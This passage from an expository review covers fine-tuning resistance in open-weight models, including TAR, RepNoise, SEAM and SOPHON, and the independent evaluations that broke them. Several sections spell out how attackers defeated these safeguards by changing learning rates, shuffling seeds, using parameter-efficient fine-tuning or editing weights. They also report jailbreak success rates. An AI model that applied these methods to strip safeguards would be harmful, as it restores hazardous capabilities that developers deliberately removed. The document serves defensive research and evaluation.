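Each weight's step is proportional to the other weight. At (a, b) = (0, 1), the network outputs 0 for every input. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged, because a was 0. The weights are now (1, 1), and the network performs the task perfectly.

At (0, 0), the network also outputs 0 for every input, so no test of its behaviour could distinguish it from the network at (0, 1). But both steps are now 0 at every learning rate. More data and more training do not help, because every example gives a gradient of 0. The recovery time is therefore infinite for plain gradient descent, even though the architecture can perform the task, a single example identifies the right function, and the learning-theory guarantee holds.

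The trap is real, but an attacker can escape it by changing the weights slightly. If the attacker moves both weights from 0 to 0.001 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1, each step at first multiplies the weights by about 1.1. After 50 steps the product ab is still only 0.014, so the network might appear not to be learning. The product then rises quickly and passes 0.8 at step 79. With a learning rate of 0.5, it passes 0.8 at step 18.

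Placing the released weights close to zero instead of exactly at zero gives a defender little protection, because training moves them away from zero exponentially. At a learning rate of 0.1, making the weights ten times smaller adds only about 24 steps. Starting from a millionth instead of a thousandth raises the total from 79 steps to about 150. An attacker who nudges the weights further, to 0.1, needs only about 30 steps.

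### Rescaling the weights

The trap at (0, 0) depends on a gradient of exactly zero, but a change of weights can also alter the speed of learning without producing such a trap. One such change is a function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights but not the network's output. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. In the network b·ReLU(ax), with a positive, multiplying a by 10 multiplies the unit's output by 10, and dividing b by 10 cancels this exactly. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same output for every x.

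Suppose an attacker wants the output for x = 1 to be 2 instead of 1, using the same squared loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output of the network that starts at (1, 1) passes 1.9 on the seventh step. The output of the network that starts at (10, 0.1) jumps to 11 on the first step and to about −71 on the second. On the third step a becomes negative, so the ReLU outputs 0, the gradient becomes zero, and further training on this example doesn't change the network.

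This apparent resistance disappears when the attacker lowers the learning rate to 0.01. The network at (10, 0.1) reaches 2.0002 in one step, while the network at (1, 1) takes more than 70 steps to pass 1.9. The rescaling has raised the curvature of the loss, which lowers the highest usable learning rate but makes each small step more effective.

Rosati and colleagues give the general rule that, under plain gradient descent, training the rescaled network is equivalent to training the original with different learning rates for different weights. Here the rate is 100 times lower for *a* and 100 times higher for *b*. The equivalence holds throughout training, but other update rules need their own analysis.

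Deep networks have many such symmetries, so the same function can be produced by many weight settings that respond differently to training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under mild conditions, two networks with identical outputs can behave very differently after a single gradient step on the same data, even when that data is harmless.

### Starting weights that contain a learning algorithm

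Besides changing the speed of learning, a network's starting weights can determine which learning algorithm gradient descent carries out, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. Suppose some algorithm can solve a learning task efficiently, meaning that the time and data it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the input. Then some network of polynomial size, with specially constructed starting weights, learns the task almost as accurately as that algorithm when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time.

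In the parity game, the same starting weights work whichever positions are secret, so they do not contain the answer. The construction uses the network as a computer, in which some weights serve as memory and gradient updates change what they store. Abbe and Sandon arrange the rest of the network so that these updates imitate the steps of the chosen algorithm.

This is compatible with the failure of gradient descent on parity. Abbe and Sandon also proved that the method fails if each step uses the average gradient over all possible examples and includes even an exponentially small amount of random noise. With fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, it does barely better than guessing, whatever the starting weights and within generous limits on the learning rate. Averaging mixes the information from different examples and leaves a signal so small that the noise hides it, while training on single examples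 preserves the details that the special network uses.

The theorem shows that for every efficiently learnable task, there is some starting point from which gradient descent can learn it. But the makers of a released model, not attackers, choose its starting point. An algorithm that learns French and ignores virology training data can also be efficient. In principle, then, makers could look for a network whose updates carry out such an algorithm whenever someone fine-tunes it.

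The theorem is about reproducing successful learning, so applying it to preventing learning is an extrapolation. The makers would first need an algorithm that reliably recognises training data about virology, however an attacker disguises it. The imitation also depends on particular training settings, and it might fail if an attacker used larger batches or a different learning rate. The theorem does not describe what the network would learn in that case. The proof shows that gradient descent can produce very strange learning behaviour, but it offers no practical way to give a language model the behaviour a defender wants.

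The starting weights also matter in more ordinary networks. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the version of parity in which every position counts, so there is only one possible target function and nothing is secret. They proved that gradient descent learns it efficiently when each starting weight takes one of two opposite values at random. Adding enough random noise to those weights prevents it from learning. A small disturbance helped the learner in the two-weight network, but this result means an attacker cannot assume that random changes will always help.

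### Trained networks that learn worse than fresh ones

All these starting points come from theory, but ordinary training can also produce weights that learn badly, a problem called loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it is a loss of the ability to learn new things. Ash and Adams reported an early modern case in 2020 and proposed a remedy called Shrink and Perturb, which repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds small random changes.

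In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training each network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a simple linear model, or worse than one, at every learning rate tested.

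A second experiment directly compared a network trained in stages with one trained from scratch. The first network began with five classes of images and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same images, and many of its units were almost never active.

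The damage was preventable. Penalizing large weights let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the two-class tasks, and Shrink and Perturb also worked well. The best method continually reset a small fraction of little-used units to new random values. But Dohare and colleagues used these methods throughout training, whereas an attacker would have to repair a network that had already lost its plasticity.

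In language models, the effect appears later and is much milder. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in repeated cycles, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

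All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, but a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. A model with 27 million weights had trained on 320 billion tokens before it did worse than it had after its first cycle. The same happened, somewhat later, when it trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

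Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve to the point at which the decline began. Extended to larger models, the curve puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights and 9 trillion for seven billion. These are long extrapolations, but they agree with results the team cites from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which billion-weight models performed worse after fine-tuning if their pretraining had exceeded 2 trillion tokens, while seven-billion-weight models showed no consistent loss after the same amount. The paper also states that the damage is especially severe when the new task differs greatly from pretraining, and that long pretraining makes a model more fragile when its weights change. This fragility matters to attackers because they need the model to remain useful.

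Loss of plasticity shows that earlier training can leave a network harder to train, which does not follow from the learning-theory argument alone. It has serious weaknesses as a defence, because it also slows the learning of harmless subjects and nobody knows how to produce it reliably. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined weight growth, inactive units and abnormal patterns of attention (which a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens), but none of these fully explained the loss of plasticity.

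Pretraining also normally makes new tasks easier to learn. In a test by Rosati and colleagues on a very small language model, a pretrained network that had not been trained on the target task learned it in about 75 steps, while the same network starting from random weights had not reached the same level after 1,000. A defence has to overcome this head start before an attacker would be better off training a new network from scratch.

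### Editing, disturbing or replacing the weights

Even if the learning-theory argument does not apply to a network, the network may offer almost no resistance, because an attacker can change the starting weights. In the two-weight network, gradient descent starting at (0, 0) stays there forever. If the attacker changes b from 0 to 1, every output is still 0, since a is still 0, but one gradient step from (0, 1) completes the task.

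Rosati and colleagues derive a general limit from this kind of edit. If a guarantee of slow recovery relies only on properties that function-preserving changes leave intact, such as the network's outputs, it must hold for every version of the network that those changes can produce, including the one that learns fastest. The guarantee can still be useful if all these versions learn slowly, but showing that the released version learns slowly is not enough to establish it.

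An attacker who cannot find a suitable edit can disturb the weights at random, reset part of the network or replace it altogether, but each option has drawbacks. A random disturbance large enough to escape a trap may also damage the abilities that made the model worth attacking, and the attacker then has to restore them with more training. Replacing the whole network means pretraining or distilling another model, and the cost of doing so sets the upper limit on the cost ratio.

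The effort an attack takes depends on how easily the attacker can tell what is wrong. In the two-weight example, anyone can see that both weights are zero. An attacker working on a network with billions of weights may have to discover which ones obstruct training and how to change them without losing useful abilities. This search may be much of the work of an attack, and a count of gradient steps leaves it out.

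## The view that resistance can be trained into a finished model

Some of the weight settings that make a model useful may also be poor starting points for learning a harmful task. Several research groups propose using gradient descent to find such weights. They reason that gradient descent can find weights that do well on almost any goal a computer can measure, and that a computer can measure how hard a task is to learn from given weights by running the training and checking the loss. A developer could therefore train a finished model to resist learning the harmful task, without repeating the pretraining.

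The idea has a precedent in meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well later rather than to perform well now. A well-known method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks in a few steps. Perhaps starting weights can also be chosen to make learning slow.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turned meta-learning to this purpose. They wanted a model that stays good at its intended task but gives an attacker no advantage over a random network on a harmful one. In general form, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

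L_useful(θ) − λ · E[L_harm(attack(θ))]

Here attack(θ) is the weights an attacker would have after fine-tuning from θ, E averages over possible attacks, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to usefulness.

This objective is bilevel, meaning it contains one optimisation inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures how well the copy has learned the task and estimates what small change to the original weights would have made it learn less well. The defender makes that change, along with one that preserves performance on the useful task, and the simulated attacker starts again from the new weights.

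Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The useful task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the harmful task was to identify the person's gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They then attacked the protected model, allowing 50 trials of different training settings per attack. At every dataset size, it learned to identify gender about as well as an untrained network did, so its pretraining no longer helped the attacker. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, made no difference. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to bring the protected model close to the untrained network's performance, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000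 steps.

A defence can maximise an attacker's loss without making the model resistant to fine-tuning. On a yes-or-no task, a model's loss is highest when it always gives the wrong answer. Such a model still separates the two answers perfectly, so an attacker only has to swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker readjust the model's final output before they measured the loss.

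The experiment used one tiny model and one harmful task, which the defenders knew in advance and had data for. Henderson and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker could get around the defense by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

### Choosing a loss to push up

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to image models in *SOPHON*. Their method alternates between making simulated fine-tuning fail and restoring the model's original ability. Each simulated run lasts 50 rounds, and the runs cover a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes.

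Deng and colleagues' main technical contribution is a change to the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for that answer is p − 1, which shrinks in size as ordinary training raises p towards 1, so training settles down. If a defender tries to raise this loss, the gradient grows as p falls, and training tends to become unstable. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose gradient is p and fades to zero as the defence succeeds. They also offer a version that pulls the model's predictions towards equal probabilities for all answers. This version needs no labels and blocks every classification task on the chosen images, not just one.

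In one experiment, researchers protected a classifier trained on ten kinds of object against learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten other classes. After 5,000 updates, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected model reached 15.2% (random guessing would score 10%). Protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. The researchers also protected an image generator against learning faces, and it learned them worse than an untrained generator did.

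These figures overstate the benefit, since an attacker who finds that the protected model does worse than a network trained from scratch will train a new network. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this. The attacker then ends up with 62.7% instead of 84.8%, and the further drop to 15.2% adds no protection. Training a small image classifier from scratch also takes little compute. A large language model is a more interesting case because training one from scratch takes far more.

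### Erasing what an attack would build on

Simulating attacks takes a lot of computation, and one proposal for language models does without it. As a text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation, which later layers use to produce the output. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful material intact and merely routes around them. A little fine-tuning can then restore the old route. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the representations themselves by minimising

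L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

α and β set the relative weights of the three terms. The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The last term raises the loss on harmful answers. The middle term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. If a representation were pure noise, later layers would get no information about the text that produced it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping a model's outputs safe to eliminating the information behind them.

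The noise term matters because a model can have a high loss on harmful answers after changing only its last few layers, while the earlier layers still encode the information an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues tested this by holding some layers fixed while they applied RepNoise to the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful examples and used a classifier to score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). When they applied RepNoise to every layer, the score after the attack was 0.08. Holding the later layers fixed hardly changed the score, but holding the earliest layers fixed removed the protection and raised it to 0.73.

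Attacks with up to 10,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of the unprotected Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.05 to as much as 0.74. With RepNoise, the score never exceeded 0.13, and the model did about as well as the original on general tests and learned harmless tasks equally well. Giving the original model more refusal training instead did not slow the attack.

Rosati and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's representations whether its input was harmful. The probe did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not improve its performance on either. This suggests that such attacks mostly exploit information a model already has, which fits the explanation that small attacks succeed because of what the starting weights contain.

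The protection extended to categories of harm left out of the defensive training, but those examples came from the same dataset. An attacker could break it by using harmful questions from a different dataset, a higher learning rate, or more data. The evidence therefore suggests resistance to attacks that resemble the defender's data, but an attacker has no reason to use one.

### Simulated attacks on a large language model

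*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) presents TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, the most influential attempt to train large language models against simulated attacks. In a talk of the same name, co-author Mazeika (2024) described TAR as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's weights instead of its inputs. The team applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 8 billion weights, mainly to keep the model from regaining knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

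TAR begins by installing an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assign a fixed random vector to every token. They train the model so that its representation of each token in hazardous text points towards that token's vector, while its predictions on ordinary text stay good. On its own, this safeguard lowers the model's WMDP-Bio score almost to chance, but fine-tuning readily removes it.

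The resistance training then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Pick one of several simulated attacks and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At points along the way, measure a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen. This loss is low when the attack is failing.
3. Measure a second loss on ordinary text. It combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for moving the model's representations away from where they were before the resistance training.
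4. Discard the copy and adjust the original weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

For biology, the simulated attacks used two collections of biological text and two learning rates. Some began with ordinary text and switched to hazardous text partway through. Measuring the loss at several points in a single 64-step attack saves computation, because each measurement gives the result of a shorter attack.

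The difficult part is working out how to adjust the original weights on the basis of a loss measured after an attack. Write the attacked weights as

θ′ = θ + Δ(θ)

where Δ is the total change made by the attack. It depends on θ, because an attack that starts elsewhere takes a different path. An exact gradient would have to follow this dependence through all 64 steps, using second derivatives of the loss, which is impractical with 8 billion weights. TAR therefore uses a first-order approximation, also common in meta-learning, that treats Δ as a constant. The defender calculates which direction would lower the tamper-resistance loss at θ′ and moves θ in that direction.

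The one-weight network shows how rough this approximation is. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of the attack leaves 0.9 of the distance to the target. Moving the starting weight by 1 therefore moves the weight after 64 steps by 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001. The approximation treats this effect as 1, so it gets the direction right but overstates the size by a factor of about 850. In a deep network the direction can be wrong too, because the approximation leaves out how the starting weights alter the course of the attack, which is what the defender most wants to control. The evidence that TAR works at all comes from experiments, and Mazeika called the result "crazy and surprising".

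### A flat loss instead of a high start

Henderson and colleagues used the obvious tamper-resistance loss, which rewards the defender for raising the attacker's cross-entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can diverge. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss very high for only the first few steps, after which the loss fell quickly and stayed low, so the defence added little to the recovery time. Capping the cross-entropy didn't fix the second problem.

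They chose to maximise entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one is right. It is highest when every token is equally probable. For Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, the maximum is ln(128,256), or about 11.76, and the cross-entropy at that point is also 11.76. Under this objective, the simulated attacker's predictions eventually stayed close to uniform at every step of the attack, so its loss was flat and high.

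The plateau in the attacker's loss lasted far longer than the attacks used in training. In one test of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, while an earlier unlearning method failed in fewer than 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training made the plateau higher and longer. Tamirisa and colleagues say this suggests that a defender can increase resistance by using more computation.

### What the attacks recovered

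The conference version of the paper reports 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the other two. The attacks generally run for 500 steps and differ in data, learning rate, batch size and update rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the relevant part of the WMDP test and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The MMLU figure excludes subjects close to the one removed from the model. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

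| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, unprotected model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous subject, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Hazardous subject, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Hazardous subject, best of four other methods after attack (average) | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| General knowledge, unprotected model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
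| General knowledge, TAR before attack | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR held on average where the other methods failed, but several attacks in biology succeeded. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the biology score at 30% or below, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The most successful attack restored nearly all of the lost score. It used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The simulated attacks had never included this kind of training. Some attacks with learning rates outside the simulated range also did well. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the highest scores after an attack were 38% and 36%, though there was less to recover because the unprotected model scored lower in those subjects.

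Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a defender can patch such gaps by simulating the attacks that exploit them. They had already done this for one kind of attack, which alternated between training on hazardous and ordinary text. It raised the biology score to 58.7% against a version of TAR whose simulations had included nothing similar. Once they added a related attack to the simulations, the score after the same attack was only 29.7%. This shows that patching can work, but also that the resistance depends heavily on which attacks the defender thinks of. Independent tests would have to establish whether it survives attackers who study the defence and design their attacks around it.

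The protection reduces general ability. The MMLU score fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. In the biology model it fell by 12.6 points, nearly a third of the original model's lead over guessing. The model lost almost a fifth of its original score, nearly twice the proportional drop on MMLU-Pro that Hossain and colleagues allow in a successful attack. A defender can choose a milder setting, such as giving the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of the weight. This kept general knowledge at 62.5% instead of 54.7%, but the average biology score after an attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

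Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the protected biology model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose by only two points.

TAR did less well at protecting refusals. Here the tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after an attack. After five attacks, jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get around refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. But before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. The TAR model also got worse at conversation. For most developers this would be a bad trade, since anyone can type a prompt and far fewer people fine-tune.

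### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed less resistance in the conference version of their paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They had run 28 attacks, by default for 1,000 steps and in some cases for 5,000. In the conference abstract, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". The average biology score after an attack also rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks were shorter.

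Tamirisa and colleagues explain in an appendix that a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds. Fine-tuning usually presents examples in random order, but because of the fault, the test attacks used orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks. After they corrected this, the resistance held for 500 steps in nearly every attack regardless of the order, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order. They had also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. This material had left the model open to certain prompts, so they cleaned the data and trained new models.

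The researchers deserve credit for the correction, and their defence still resists fine-tuning much better than the methods they compared it with. But the correction suggests that the defence had partly adapted to accidental features of its training, such as the order of the examples, which an attacker can change without extra effort.

### Tying harmful learning to collapse

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge out of an attacked model, the model usually lost much of its general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility, but they note that an innocent user would damage the model in the same way by fine-tuning it on data that happened to include hazardous text.

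Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) make such damage the aim in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their method, SEAM, works on the relation between two gradients at the released weights: g_harm, calculated on harmful examples, and g_useful, calculated on ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss, the loss on ordinary text changes by approximately

−η · (g_harm · g_useful)

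When the gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the step also improves the model's ordinary predictions. SEAM trains the weights until the gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative, so every step towards the harmful task makes those ordinary predictions worse.

This formula holds only near the released weights, and a short attack might succeed before doing much damage to the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also raise the model's initial loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to reduce it further. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and helps keep it stable. Calculating how the angle between two gradients depends on the weights would normally require second derivatives, but Wang and colleagues estimate this by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

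On Llama-2-7b, SEAM barely changed the average score on four general tests before any attack, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The model also learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. In the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. It stayed mostly harmless at low learning rates, but at the highest rate its general score dropped below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests, and its answers became useless. Wang and colleagues found the collapsed model extremely hard to repair.

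They count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score ends above 10% while the general score stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate test, they built the defence with seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score reached 11.7% and the general score stayed at 49.7%. This attack narrowly succeeded by their own standard, while the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack.

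An attacker would naturally respond to SEAM by training on harmful and ordinary examples together, using the ordinary ones to preserve the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues tried mixtures in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful. When a fifth were harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's reached only 9.5% and its general ability survived. They report that SEAM also withstood some other adaptive attacks, but they leave to future work attacks designed to learn a harmful task while preserving general ability. These attacks matter most, because SEAM no longer deters an attacker who can do both. They also have not tested SEAM on very large models.

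### Separating harmful from harmless requests

Among the newer methods, Hossain and colleagues rank one called Triplet as a leading defence of those that developers can add to a finished model. Simko, Sachan and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It takes its name from the triplet loss, an established tool that compares three items: an anchor, a second item that should be similar to it, and a third that should be different. If d is the distance between two representations and m is a chosen margin, the loss is

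max(0, d(anchor, similar) − d(anchor, different) + m)

The triplet loss falls to zero once the different item is farther from the anchor than the similar one by at least a margin m. Triplet applies this loss to a language model's internal representations, so that those of harmful and harmless requests end up far apart. During training, it also searches for harmful requests whose representations are still close to those of harmless ones.

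Triplet reshapes the model's internal representations and never simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the weights, so it has more in common with RepNoise than with TAR. Its designers built it mainly to withstand jailbreaks and attacks on those representations. Two of them also worked on *TamperBench*, the comparison in which it did well, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. If the ranking holds up, it weakens the case for bilevel training in particular, because a method that needs less compute and doesn't simulate the attacker's fine-tuning would have done at least as well.

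## Whether trained-in resistance survives a well-informed attacker

In their preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR the first method to prove robust under the rigorous attacks they considered. They chose those attacks themselves, as the developers of RepNoise and SEAM did for theirs, but an attacker who has read the papers can choose different ones. Several groups have since taken that role, and most used simple methods. They repeated the published attacks, changed one setting, or trained for longer.

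### Repeating the published attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough re-examination, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team included Qi, who had led the 2023 work that removed refusals from chat models with ten examples, and Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. They tested RepNoise and TAR on the protected models that the developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers claimed to resist.

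They began by running the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. RepNoise's own test code had always used the same order. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR's biology safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack passed 60%, close to the original model's score. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an attack that works one time in five has about a two-in-three chance of working at least once in five attempts.

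Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise lost its advantage over the unprotected model. A modest change to the learning-rate schedule made one of the unreliable attacks on TAR succeed every time. The attack had probably been unreliable because its first updates were large enough to damage the model. Under the original settings, the TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, whereas with a more stable start the loss fell smoothly towards zero. The rescaled two-weight network likewise broke down only when the steps were too large.

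The results also cast doubt on whether either defence removes information, as its developers intended. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its readiness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its hazardous biology score after training on text that its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had used to preserve its ordinary abilities. The TAR result is weaker evidence because they found some hazardous material in the data they used for this purpose, but the RepNoise result is hard to explain unless the model still contained the information.

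Sometimes the information was accessible without any fine-tuning. The first released version of the TAR biology model scored no better than guessing in the standard test format. It scored above 45% when the same questions were asked in its usual chat format and people or GPT-4o read its full answers. A second version closed this gap but was overly cautious with harmless biology questions.

TAR's original biology evaluation averaged results over 28 attacks, which hid some of the defence's weakness. Twenty of the attacks used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and both broke the defence, but they made up only a fourteenth of the average.

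Qi and colleagues use the example of a burglary-resistant safe to show how claims about a defence should be stated. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can tell from the rating what it doesn't cover. A developer could likewise specify which changes to the weights a defence resists and what limits it assumes on the attacker, then search hard for failures within those limits and report the worst one. RepNoise and TAR both had stated limits, but they failed within them.

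### How a slow learning rate can look like resistance

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate more systematically. They attacked nine trained-in defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped develop. They used five learning rates, with three random seeds per rate, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The longest runs lasted 510 steps.

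The table shows six of the nine. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test, is an unlearning method that scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text. NPO and GradDiff train a model to give such text a lower probability. ELM is another unlearning method.

| | Score before attack | Result at a rate of 10⁻⁶ | Steps to pass 60% at 10⁻⁵ | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
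| Unprotected | 48.2% | passed 60% in 93 steps | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | passed 60% in 120 steps | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 40 | 40 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 510 steps of fine-tuning barely changed TAR's score. At 10⁻⁵, the score passed 60% in about 66 steps. Someone who tested only the lower rate could truthfully report that TAR withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning. Six other methods also withstood 500 steps at the lower rate, but gave way within about 70 steps at the higher one.

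Under the update rule in these tests, the size of each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ can move the weights about as far as 51 steps at 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning needed 66 steps at the higher rate to overcome TAR, so the low-rate run may have ended too soon. That doesn't fully explain the results for methods such as RepNoise, which fine-tuning overcame in only 30 steps at the higher rate. But Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below 10⁻⁶, so the low-rate test was close to the point where fine-tuning stops working on any model. The unprotected model still learned at that rate, so the defences had some effect, though far less than the low-rate test alone would suggest.

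An attacker will use whichever rate works best. At that rate, the attack took 66 steps on TAR and 10 on the unprotected model, a ratio of about 6.6. The other eight methods had ratios between 2 and 5. These figures are rough because the step counts appear to go up in tens and the unprotected model started with a higher score. An attacker who didn't know the best rate and tried all five on TAR would need about 850 steps, which is still little training.

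In the same sweep, GradDiff lasted about as long as TAR at 10⁻⁵, even though it doesn't simulate any attacks. TAR's simulated attacks therefore seem to add much less resistance than the flat loss curves in its original tests implied, though GradDiff's results varied too much between seeds to prove that the simulations add nothing.

### Wider comparisons

WMDP-Bio measures knowledge, whereas *TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests after an attack, and it searches for the most effective settings for each attack. Five of its 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which developers had already added their own defences. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Eight points of this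 gap came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Triplet, which the published benchmark lists as CRL, no longer looks like a leading defence. Its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the unprotected model's. It helped against harmless fine-tuning, after which its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model.

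Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level on both chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10% and still did not stop the models from becoming harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These tests used the settings from each original paper, which may not suit a different model.

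Most evaluations compare a model before an attack with the same model afterwards. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measured it every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning, because a defence that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50, even if both end in the same place. At each point they calculated

safety × capability

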